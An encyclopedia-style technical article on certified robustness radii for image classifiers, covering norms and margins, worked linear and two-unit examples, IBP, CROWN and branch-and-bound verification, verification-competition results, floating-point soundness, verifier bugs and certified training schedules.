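# Robustness radius bounds in machine learning: tuning a model until a perturbation radius is certified, and the limits of doing so

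## What a robustness radius is and what a certificate promises

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Most image classifiers are neural networks, and a network that labels almost every ordinary photograph correctly will often mislabel one after a change too small to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, called an input altered in this way an adversarial example. They searched for tiny changes to pictures that AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, had classified correctly, and found changes that made it label several ordinary-looking pictures "ostrich". Random changes rarely have this effect. When the researchers added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still classified about half correctly, but it misclassified all of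 them after changes roughly a sixteenth as large that were chosen by search.

A robustness radius bound is a proven distance around an input within which no change can alter a classifier's prediction. Researchers also call the proof a certificate. It covers every change within that distance, whereas testing the classifier against attacks shows only how it handles the changes someone tried.

### Distance, ball, margin and radius

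A bound of this kind uses a norm to measure the size of a change. The change is a list of numbers δ = (δ₁, …, δ_d), one for each input value. The ℓ2 norm is its straight-line length, √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²). The ℓ∞ norm is its largest entry, ignoring signs. For example, the change (0.3, −0.4) has an ℓ2 norm of 0.5 and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.4.

The perturbation ball of radius r around an input is the set of all inputs within distance r of it, measured in the stated norm. With two input values, the ℓ2 ball is a disc. The ℓ∞ ball is a square because each value can change by up to r independently of the other.

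A classifier computes a score for every label and predicts the label with the highest score. The margin is the highest score minus the second highest. If "cat" scores 4.1 and the next label, "dog", scores 2.6, the margin is 1.5. The robustness radius is the largest distance around the input within which the prediction stays the same, which is the distance to the nearest point where another label ties with the predicted one. A certified radius is a proved lower bound on the robustness radius.

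Published definitions of the robustness radius differ in what they compare the model's prediction on a perturbed input with. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, use the true label, so an input that the model gets wrong has radius zero. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, uses the model's original prediction, so a misclassified input can have a large radius. Zhao's definition separates stability from correctness, which is a good reason to prefer it.

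### What 2/255 and 8/255 mean for an image

An ordinary digital image stores the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually rescale these numbers to run from 0 to 1, so one step of brightness becomes 1/255. They write ε (epsilon) for the target radius, which they fix in advance. An ℓ∞ radius of ε = 2/255 lets each brightness value change by up to two steps, and ε = 8/255, about 0.031, lets each change by up to eight. A value of 120 could then become anything from 112 to 128.

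A perturbation may change every brightness value in an image at once, each by up to the radius. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three values each, or 3,072 values in total. At a radius of 8/255 the change is usually hard to see, but *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports that a viewer could make it out on close inspection in a minority of images.

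### A linear classifier, worked exactly

A formula gives the exact robustness radius of a linear classifier with two labels, so no bound is needed. The classifier multiplies each value of the input x by a weight, then adds the results and a constant b to get a score, w·x + b. The sign of the score determines the predicted label, and its absolute value is the margin.

Take weights w = (3, 4), constant b = −5 and input x = (3, 1). The score is 3 × 3 + 4 × 1 − 5 = 8, so the prediction is "positive", and it changes where the score reaches zero. As Zhao sets out, the distance to that line is

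radius = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

and p is the norm that measures the change to the input. The norm q applied to the weights is known as the dual norm. For p = 2 the dual is again the ℓ2 norm. For p = ∞ it is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values.

In the ℓ2 norm, the weights have length √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the radius is 8/5 = 1.6. The nearest point on the line is (2.04, −0.28), where the score is 6.12 − 1.12 − 5 = 0. In the ℓ∞ norm the divisor is 3 + 4 = 7, and the radius is 8/7, about 1.14.

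The sum of absolute weights appears because an ℓ∞ limit applies to each input value separately. An attacker who may move each value by up to r can lower both by r, which reduces the score by 3r + 4r = 7r and brings it from 8 to zero when r = 8/7. An ℓ2 limit applies to the combined length of the two moves, so a larger change to one value leaves less room to change the other. The attacker does best by changing the values in proportion to their weights, which lowers the score by only 5 per unit of distance.

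If a linear model has n inputs and its weights have average size m, an ℓ∞ change of size ε can shift its score by εmn. With thousands of inputs, the shift can be very large even though no single input changes by more than ε. This is the core of the explanation that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave for adversarial examples in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of the images. After the worst-case change at ε = 0.25, it misclassified 99%.

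The formula extends to more than two labels. For each rival label, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, divide the predicted label's lead by the dual norm of the difference between the two labels' weights, then take the smallest result. A deep network has no such fixed weights. Its scores change at different rates for different inputs, and computing the exact radius is generally infeasible.

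### Closing in on an unknown radius

We can still bound the radius from above and below, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes. Any successful attack gives an upper bound, because the radius cannot exceed the size of a change known to work. A proof gives a lower bound.

In the linear example, the radius can be bounded without the formula. Suppose an attacker tries the point (2, −1). The score there is 6 − 4 − 5 = −3, so the prediction has flipped. The point is √5 ≈ 2.24 from the original input in the ℓ2 norm, so the radius is at most 2.24. Now suppose an analyst can show only that the score never changes by more than 8 per unit of distance. The original score is 8, so reaching zero takes at least one unit, and the radius is at least 1. The true value is 1.6. A better attack would lower the upper bound and a sharper analysis would raise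 the lower bound, but a failed attack changes neither, however long it ran.

### Verification, certification and certifiability

Verification checks whether a model's prediction holds over the whole ball of a radius ε chosen in advance, while certification computes a radius within which the prediction holds. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Lipschitz Thinking*, but warn that usage varies between research communities.

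A verifier is sound if it never labels a non-robust prediction robust. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves robustness or finds a counterexample. An incomplete verifier can also return "unknown", either because the prediction is not robust or because the analysis is too coarse to prove that it is. A complete verifier can serve as a certifier through binary search over the radius. In the linear example, checking radii 2, 1, 1.5 and 1.75 would return not robust, robust, robust and not robust, and further checks would converge on 1.6.

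Robustness and certifiability are also different properties, and a model can have either without the other. The linear model of 3s and 7s is certifiable because the formula gives an exact radius for any image, but it is not robust, since almost all of those radii are below 0.25. Brau and colleagues describe the reverse case, a network that is robust but that no practical method can certify.

### Three kinds of accuracy

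A robustness radius describes one input, so reports on a whole model give the share of test inputs that meet some condition. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the model classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and that have a proof of robustness at radius ε. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a given set of attacks within that radius. True robust accuracy, the share that are both correctly classified and actually robust at ε, lies between certified and empirical robust accuracy.

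*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports all three for pairs of networks with the same architecture. They trained a "teacher" on attacked images, which is called adversarial training. They trained a "student" partly to imitate the teacher and partly to minimize a loss that includes a computed upper bound on the worst-case error, which is a form of certified training. The attacks came from AutoAttack, a standard suite.

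| CIFAR-10 network | ε | Clean | Empirical robust | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| Student | 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| Teacher | 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| Student | 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

At a radius of 2/255, the student misclassifies 2,079 of every 10,000 images without any attack, and attacks succeed on another 1,082. The verifier proves 6,508 robust. The remaining 331 have neither a successful attack nor a proof, so the student's robust accuracy lies in a narrow range, between 65.08% and 68.39%.

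The teacher is more accurate than the student both on clean images and under attack, and may well be the more robust network. But the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, which is the basis for the "about 0%", so the teacher offers no useful guarantee to a buyer who needs one. Its true robust accuracy at 2/255 could in principle be anywhere up to 72.41%.

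Comparing published figures requires checking their definitions first. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026), for instance, uses "empirical robust accuracy" for the share of inputs that a verifier has proved robust, which is nearly the opposite of the more common meaning.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate proves that a model's prediction stays the same within the certified radius, whether or not that prediction is correct. If a model misclassifies a lorry as a bird, a certificate at 8/255 proves that it will also classify every other input within that radius as a bird. Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, but measuring it requires labelled test data, and the true labels of new inputs are not available once the model is in use.

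The proof also covers only one input, one norm and one radius. The linear example has an ℓ2 radius of 1.6, but lowering both inputs by 1.6, a change whose ℓ∞ norm is also 1.6, takes the score from 8 to −3.2. Norms don't match what people regard as a small change, either. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* compares its attacks at 8/255 with a harmless edit, trimming an image by two pixels and resizing it, and the two are about equal on one standard measure of perceived difference (0.067 and 0.074). But the trim shifts every edge in the picture, and pixels along a sharp edge can change by far more than 8/255, which a certificate at that radius doesn't cover.

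The target function is the true relation between inputs and correct outputs, which the model is meant to learn. Requiring a constant prediction over a ball makes sense only if the target function is constant there too. Szegedy and colleagues assumed this, writing that imperceptibly tiny changes "do not normally change the underlying class" of an image. Goodfellow and colleagues restricted the assumption to problems with "well-separated classes" and to changes so small that the sensor or the storage format would discard them.

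The radii in common use are much larger than one step of brightness (1/255), so someone has to judge whether the true label still stays the same within them. *SORA* (2026), which presents a method for adversarial training, uses the customary 8/255 for most of its datasets but 3/255 for greyscale images of tissue, partly to avoid changing the true label. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019), an attack at 16/255, then a usual radius for large photographs, erased the kerb beside a bobsled and added faint shapes to the white background.

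If the correct label changes inside the certified ball, the certificate proves that the model is wrong somewhere in that ball. Suppose that in the linear example the correct label switches at a distance of 1 from the input. A model with a certified radius of 1.6 gives the same label on both sides of the switch, so it must be wrong on one of them. One therefore has to ask whether the label should stay constant over a ball before asking how large a radius the model can achieve.

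### From broken defences to proofs

Mathematicians were using a "stability radius" by the early 1960s, before the idea was used in machine learning. In control theory, the term often means the size of the smallest disturbance to a system's parameters that makes it unstable. Attacks on classifiers also predate deep learning. According to *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, the earliest systematic work dealt with spammers who reworded messages to get past linear filters. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradients to find evasions of several widely used classifiers, including neural networks. A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the input moves the score fastest. Szegedy and colleagues' work on deep image networks also came out in 2013.

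Defences followed quickly, and most failed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences without proofs from a single year of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven only made the gradient useless to an attacker, for example by adding randomness or a step with no usable derivative. The paper's attacks replaced such steps with smooth approximations or averaged over the randomness, and broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partially. Adversarial training held up better, with 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of about 8/255.

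Two years later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more published defences, even though the inventors had tried to test each one against attacks designed specifically for it. As Athalye and colleagues point out, one working attack is enough to refute a defence, so the defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

Only a proof can show that. Szegedy and colleagues sketched one in 2013 by bounding how much each layer of a network can amplify a change, but for real networks the combined bound was far too loose to be useful. In 2017 Hein and Andriushchenko derived the first guarantees specific to an individual input. *Reluplex* (2017) presented a solver that could prove or disprove properties of a network exactly, and tested it on networks from a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. These networks were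 about ten times larger than those earlier methods could handle.

Certified radii now come mainly from three sources: verifiers that analyse a finished network, networks built with a known limit on how fast their scores can change, and randomised smoothing. Randomised smoothing takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input and gives a radius that holds with a stated confidence. Scale is still a problem for all three. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) finds no defence that satisfactorily combines provable guarantees with scalability and practical robustness to the attacks that deployed systems face.

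## Computing a certified radius for a trained network

Most networks that verifiers can handle alternate affine and ReLU steps. An affine step multiplies its inputs by weights and adds constants, as the linear classifier does. A ReLU step, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), replaces every negative value with zero. To check a prediction at radius ε, a verifier searches the perturbation ball for the smallest margin. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) explain in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that only the sign of that minimum matters. If it is positive, the label cannot change.

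Computing the minimum margin exactly is often too slow, so verifiers compute a provable lower bound on it. A positive bound proves robustness at ε, but a negative one is inconclusive because the bound may be loose.

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to compare the main methods:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

score = h₁ + h₂ − 1

As before, the sign of the score gives the label. At the input (1, 0) both units equal 1, so the score is 1 and the prediction is "positive" with a margin of 1. In the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around this input, x₁ ranges from 1 − ε to 1 + ε and x₂ from −ε to ε.

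### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the cheapest method. It pushes a lower and an upper limit for every value through the network, layer by layer, at roughly the cost of two ordinary predictions. For an affine step y = w·x + b, write each input interval as a centre c and a half-width r. Then

centre of y = w·c + b, half-width of y = |w|·r

where |w| is the list of weights with their signs removed. ReLU never decreases, so it turns an interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The final intervals contain every output that the network can produce within the ball, and usually many that it cannot.

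In the example, x₁ + x₂ has centre 1 and half-width 2ε, and so does x₁ − x₂. Up to ε = 0.5 neither interval reaches below zero, and ReLU leaves both unchanged. Each unit is therefore at least 1 − 2ε, which gives

score ≥ (1 − 2ε) + (1 − 2ε) − 1 = 1 − 4ε.

This is positive for every ε below 0.25, so IBP certifies a radius of up to 0.25.

The true radius is twice as large. When both units are active, the score is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) − 1 = 2x₁ − 1, and x₂ cancels. Its exact minimum is 2(1 − ε) − 1 = 1 − 2ε, which reaches zero at ε = 0.5.

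IBP loses the other half because it bounds the two units separately, even though they share their inputs. h₁ is smallest at x₁ = 1 − ε and x₂ = −ε, while h₂ is smallest at x₁ = 1 − ε and x₂ = +ε, so the bound adds two minima that no single input can produce. This looseness builds up from layer to layer in a deep network, and IBP rarely proves much about a network that wasn't trained with such bounds.

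### Linear relaxation

CROWN, a 2018 method, accounts for the dependence between units that share inputs. It bounds each unit by linear functions of the values that feed it, then substitutes these bounds backwards from the score until the bound on the score depends only on the network's inputs.

ReLU is already linear when its input interval [l, u] lies on one side of zero: the output is z itself or 0. Such a unit is stable. A unit is unstable when l < 0 < u, and CROWN then encloses the bent graph between two straight lines:

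αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, and the lower line passes through its corner. Every slope α in the range gives a valid bound, so a verifier can tune α to get the best one, as α-CROWN does by gradient ascent. For a lower bound on the margin, CROWN uses the lower line for units with a positive weight and the upper line for those with a negative weight. This gives a linear lower bound a·x + c. Its minimum over the ball around x₀ is a·x₀ + c − ε‖a‖_q, with the same dual norm as in the formula for a linear classifier.

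At the input (1, 0), both units are stable up to ε = 0.5. The substitution cancels x₂ and gives 2x₁ − 1, so CROWN certifies the full radius of 0.5.

Unstable units make it less exact. Take the same network at the input (0, 0), where the score is −1 and the prediction is "negative". The margin is now 1 − h₁ − h₂. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ run from −2ε to 2ε, so both units are unstable at every radius. The upper line for each unit is (z + 2ε)/2, and adding the two gives

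h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 2ε ≤ 3ε.

CROWN therefore proves a margin of at least 1 − 3ε and certifies radii up to 1/3. IBP again gives a lower bound of 1 − 4ε and a certified radius of 0.25. The true minimum margin is again 1 − 2ε, reached at (ε, 0) for example, so the true radius is 0.5.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound closes the remaining gap by splitting the problem into cases. In one case the input to an unstable unit is positive and in the other it is negative, so the unit is linear in both. The verifier bounds each case separately, sets aside those it can prove and splits the others again. At ε = 0.4 around the input (0, 0), this goes as follows:

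| Case | h₁ + h₂ at most | Margin at least |
|---|---|---|
| No split | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The second row and the last two rows cover the whole ball, and the margin is positive in all three, so the prediction is robust at ε = 0.4. The same three cases prove robustness for any ε below 0.5.

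With n unstable units there are up to 2ⁿ cases, so speed depends on good bounds and on choosing which unit to split. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, includes the conditions of each split in its linear bounds and processes many cases in parallel on a GPU. It can also split the input ball into smaller boxes, which works well when a network has few inputs.

Results from the field's annual competition give an idea of what branching adds. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe SuperSimple, an entry that runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, without branching. It produced 544 proofs in the main track, against 1,982 for α,β-CROWN, which does branch. This gap somewhat overstates the benefit of branching, because several benchmarks deliberately left out problems that plain CROWN can prove. SuperSimple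 solved 149 of 150 problems on a set of malware classifiers, so it makes sense to try the methods that need less compute first.

### From a fixed radius to the largest certified one

The binary search over the radius, or bisection, also works with a verifier that sometimes gives no answer:

1. Set *low* to 0 and *high* to the distance of any successful attack.
2. Run the verifier at a radius halfway between them.
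3. After a proof, raise *low* to that radius. After a counterexample, reduce *high* to the counterexample's distance from the input.
4. After a timeout or an "unknown", leave *high* where it is and try a smaller radius, still above *low*.
5. Stop when the gap is small enough or the time runs out, and report *low*.

Suppose an attack on the prediction at (0, 0) succeeds at (0.9, 0). Branch and bound proves robustness at radius 0.45. It might then find the counterexample (0.6, 0) when tested at 0.675, and (0.51, 0) when tested at 0.525. It then proves robustness at 0.48, so the true radius is between 0.48 and 0.51. CROWN alone returns "unknown" at 0.45, proves robustness at 0.225, returns "unknown" at 0.3375, and proves robustness at about 0.28. With CROWN, the certified radius so far is 0.28, and the upper limit is still 0.9.

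A timeout is not evidence that a prediction is fragile. An analyst who lowers *high* after a timeout will report a narrow range that may not contain the true radius. Timeouts are most likely near the true radius, where bisection spends most of its time, because the smallest margin there is almost zero and even a slightly loose bound fails to certify the prediction.

The same uncertainty affects certified accuracy, which counts a timeout as a failure. Ladner and colleagues include results for six image networks that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained to be certifiable. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and 2,994 of the 60,000 runs timed out. Those timeouts used about 35 days of computing time, and runs this long also limit how many candidate models a developer can compare.

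Timeouts can affect how two of the networks compare, both for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255. The standard network has a certified accuracy of 66.04%, and verification timed out on 6.58% of images. For a wider version, the figures are 60.28% and 14.33%. If the predictions on all the timed-out images were in fact robust, the networks' robust accuracies would be 72.62% and 74.61%. The standard network therefore has the better guarantee so far, but the results do not establish which network is more robust.

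### Why exact verification is hard

The 2017 *Reluplex* paper proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A method that was fast on every network could therefore also be used to quickly solve thousands of other problems for which no fast method is known. One of these is 3-SAT, which is fairly easy to turn into a question about robustness.

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list. A typical clause is "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". If each variable is a network input between 0 (false) and 1 (true), the possible inputs form an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around the point (0.5, …, 0.5).

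For inputs of exactly 0 or 1, the unit ReLU(b − a − c) equals 1 if the example clause fails and 0 if it holds. A term x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable x rules out values in between, since it is zero at 0 and 1 and positive between them. The sum of all these terms is zero when the inputs are all 0 or 1 and satisfy every clause, and positive otherwise. If this sum is the margin, the prediction is robust over the ball exactly when the clauses have no solution.

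NP-completeness describes the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. The 2026 competition included 100 networks that encode 3-SAT problems in a similar way, with up to 100 variables. Four verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, solved them all.

### What current verifiers can handle

The organisers of the competition, known as VNN-COMP, run every verifier on cloud machines of equal cost. The 2026 main track had 3,373 problems, each with its own time limit. α,β-CROWN came first and solved 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It had also won the previous year (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Vibecheck came second in 2026 with 3,108 problems solved. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

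The overall percentage hides large differences between kinds of network:

| Networks | Parameters | Input values | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs, two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 36 of 45 |
| Residual networks, 100 image classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
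| Residual network, 200 image classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| VGG16, a large image network | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The collision-avoidance networks come from the *Reluplex* paper. Verifying them originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Three verifiers now solve all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. But for the traffic-sign networks, all 36 answers are counterexamples, and no verifier proved any prediction robust.

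The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger transformer, yet α,β-CROWN proved every property in the VGG16 benchmark. That benchmark had only 18 properties, however, and some of them allowed only one pixel to change, which probably leaves most units stable. The transformer problems allow every pixel to change, at a radius of 1/255, and transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU.

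These transformers are also far smaller than those in use. To make verification feasible, the benchmark's designers cut the number of layers to two or three and replaced one standard component. The resulting networks classify only about 60% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. The smallest model in the paper that introduced vision transformers has 86 million parameters, over 1,000 times as many as the benchmark's transformers. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion, more than two million times as many as the benchmark's transformers. Exact verification is not feasible for models of that kind.

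Small networks have real uses, though, and the competition covers properties other than robustness. Some problems involve checking whether a drone controller is stable, whether predicted power grid settings respect the grid's physical limits, or whether a database component's error stays within bounds.

### Proofs about real numbers, networks that round

Most verifiers prove statements about a network that computes with real numbers. A deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so it rounds after each operation. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, where rounding removes the 1. The order of operations can also change the result. In 64-bit arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. The order in which a deployed network adds numbers can depend on the hardware, the software library and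 how many inputs it processes at once.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that differences between computing environments can invalidate a proof. They built digit classifiers whose behavior depends on the environment. One classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but only 0.11% in 32-bit. All ten verifier configurations they tested, including three of β-CROWN, failed to detect a change of this kind.

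The researchers designed these networks to deceive, so the result matters most to someone who receives a network from a supplier they don't trust. In an ordinary network, rounding errors are usually tiny and could invalidate a proof mainly when the proved margin is close to zero. A sensible precaution is to require a proved margin much larger than the differences between the same network's scores on different machines.

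IBP can also cover the rounded computation if the deployed network always adds numbers in one known order and the verifier follows that order at the same precision, rounding its bounds outwards. If the order can vary, the guarantee no longer holds. Szász and colleagues offer no verifier that solves the general problem, and they expect any solution to need strong assumptions about where the network will run. PyRAT came third in 2026, and its developers claim floating-point soundness only on ordinary processors, not on GPUs.

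Another approach is to verify the program code that implements the network, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested seven general-purpose software verifiers on 912 such programs, with 900 seconds for each. Most runs gave no answer. Of the 970 definite verdicts, 213 were wrong, though nearly all of these were false alarms rather than false proofs.

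Rounding also complicates counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample must lie exactly within the allowed inputs, and the organisers recompute its output with one fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property only if a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the verifier still gets its points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another verifier's proof.

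### Bugs in the verifiers

Verifiers are complicated programs, and a bug can produce a false proof even when the underlying method is sound. Such errors are hard to notice because nobody knows the right answer to the hardest problems. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for all the vision-transformer problems. No other entrant could find a counterexample, but the proofs were later found to be unsound.

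Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) created problems with known answers in *SoundnessBench*. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen points inside the perturbation ball while resisting attacks everywhere else. They kept only the points that strong attacks failed to find, which left 206 hidden counterexamples. A verifier that reports a proof of robustness for one of these problems must contain an error.

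Three well-known verifiers have given false proofs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did so for two networks with average pooling, a step that averages neighbouring values. Both used the auto_LiRPA library, which handled average pooling as if the averaging windows never overlapped or left gaps. The library's developers fixed the bug, and both verifiers now include the fix. The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs for three networks, including on 19 of 20 problems for two transformers. Its developers suspected the connection to an external solver, Gurobi, but the exact cause remains unknown.

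Running a second verifier is a weak check on a certificate if both verifiers use the same library to compute their bounds, because a bug in that library can affect both.

The problem persisted in the 2026 competition. Ladner and colleagues count one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and 955 for Agate, an early prototype. These figures include missing or invalid counterexamples, so not every incorrect result is a false proof. Agate's developer attributed its poor score partly to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, and has since fixed the bug and extended the tests. Another entrant, SobolBox, uses sampling and optimisation to conclude that a property holds, and its developer calls those verdicts "high-confidence but unsound".

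In a 2026 result that resembles the Marabou case, a verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. No entrant found a counterexample to any of the 200 problems. But the benchmark's designers warn that it may not expose soundness errors, because they removed most problems with known counterexamples. ACT also had ten incorrect results on other benchmarks. Its 77 additional proofs need independent confirmation before anyone relies on them.

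Some researchers are now checking that the verifiers themselves are correct. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) models one component of a verifier called VeRAPAk in Dafny, a language for machine-checked proofs, and tests the Python code against the same requirements with automatically generated inputs. A more general remedy is for a verifier to write out each proof in a form that a much simpler program can check. A few verifiers can already do this, and the competition's organisers want to require it eventually. Until then, a buyer should ask which verifier and version produced a certificate, at what numerical precision, and whether a verifier with independent code for computing bounds reached the same result.

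## Training a network so that its radius can be proved

Verifiers prove little about networks trained in the ordinary way, and they also fail on many networks that hold up well against attacks. Certified training deals with both problems by computing a verifier's bound at every training step and adjusting the weights to improve it.

### The worst case as a training target

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that shrinks as the correct label's lead over the other labels grows. The usual loss is cross-entropy. With two labels it equals

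L(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)),

where m is the lead of the correct label, negative when the network is wrong. Each further label adds another exponential term inside the logarithm. Ordinary training minimises the average of L over the training examples. Robust training minimises the average of its worst value in each perturbation ball:

min over weights θ of the average over examples (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(m(x + δ, y; θ)) ]

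Kaulen and colleagues credit this min-max objective to Aleksander Madry and colleagues, who stated it in 2018. The inner maximum is the verification problem again, since the loss is highest where the lead is smallest. Solving it exactly is infeasible because a training run must do so millions of times, so every practical method approximates it.

Adversarial training approximates the worst-case loss from below. It runs an attack on each training image and uses the loss at the point the attack reaches. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes several small steps in the direction that raises the loss and moves back into the ball whenever a step leaves it. PGD may miss the worst point, so its loss is at most the worst-case loss. Certified training approximates the worst-case loss from above by computing L from a proved lower bound on the lead.

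The two-unit network from the previous section shows the difference. In this example, the input is (1, 0), ε is 0.3, and the correct label is "positive".

| At ε = 0.3 | Lead m | Loss L(m) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean input (1, 0) | 1 | 0.31 |
| Attack that stops at (0.8, 0.2) | 0.6 | 0.44 |
| True worst case | 0.4 | 0.51 |
| IBP bound | −0.2 | 0.80 |

The true worst case cannot exceed the IBP figure, so reducing that figure lowers the limit on the worst case. Reducing the attack figure does not guarantee this, because the attack may miss the worst point.

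### Why resisting attacks is not enough

The adversarially trained teacher of Melis and colleagues withstood attacks on 72.41% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 2/255, but they could not verify its robustness on any of the ten images they tried. Ten images are weak evidence, because a verifier that could handle a quarter of all images would still fail on all ten about 6% of the time.

In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) ran a larger check on similar networks, with 500 images and up to 600 seconds for each. The verifier proved 1.2% of images robust at 2/255 and none at 8/255, compared with 64.4% and 35.8% for networks of the same architecture that De Palma trained to be certifiable. The larger check supports the ten-image result on CIFAR-10. That result is less reliable on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, where Melis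 and colleagues again verified none of ten images at 1/255 but De Palma's adversarially trained network reached 17.4%.

The failures probably occur because these networks have too many unstable ReLU units for branch and bound. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) fed randomly perturbed handwritten digits from MNIST to several networks and counted the units that switched. Adversarial training left fewer of these units than ordinary training. At a radius of 0.1, IBP training left only about a third as many as a strong adversarial method.

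### The training procedure

Most certified training now follows a similar schedule. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Melis and colleagues use the following one, with settings mainly from the *CTBENCH* code. An epoch is one pass through the training images.

1. **Initialise.** Scale the starting weights so that the intervals grow at a constant rate from layer to layer.
2. **Warm up.** Train for one epoch at ε = 0, which amounts to training on clean images.
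3. **Ramp up.** Raise ε smoothly to its target over 80 epochs, and raise the weight of the verified loss along with it. A target of 8/255 takes 120 epochs.
4. **Regularise.** During the ramp, add a penalty that keeps the intervals and the balance of active units under control. Throughout, add a small penalty on the absolute size of the weights.
5. **Settle.** Continue at the full radius up to epoch 160, cutting the learning rate to a fifth at epochs 120 and 140.
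6. **Verify.** Freeze the weights, attack each correctly classified test image, and try to prove the survivors with IBP, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, then α,β-CROWN.

The original IBP recipe mixes clean and verified loss explicitly:

total loss = κ · L_clean + (1 − κ) · L_verified

Kaulen and colleagues describe lowering κ from 1 to 0 during the ramp, which at first took hundreds of epochs. A developer can stop lowering κ before it reaches 0, which preserves more clean accuracy but weakens the guarantee.

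The ramp matters because a network with near-random weights has very wide intervals at the full radius. The quickest way to narrow them is to suppress units, and units that become inactive early are hard to reactivate. In *Adaptive Certified Training*, Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2023) removed the ramp on CIFAR-10 with a maximum radius of 8.8/255, and every method they tried scored lower on their combined measure of accuracy and robustness. Giving the clean loss a weight of 0.8 partly offset the drop for plain IBP training.

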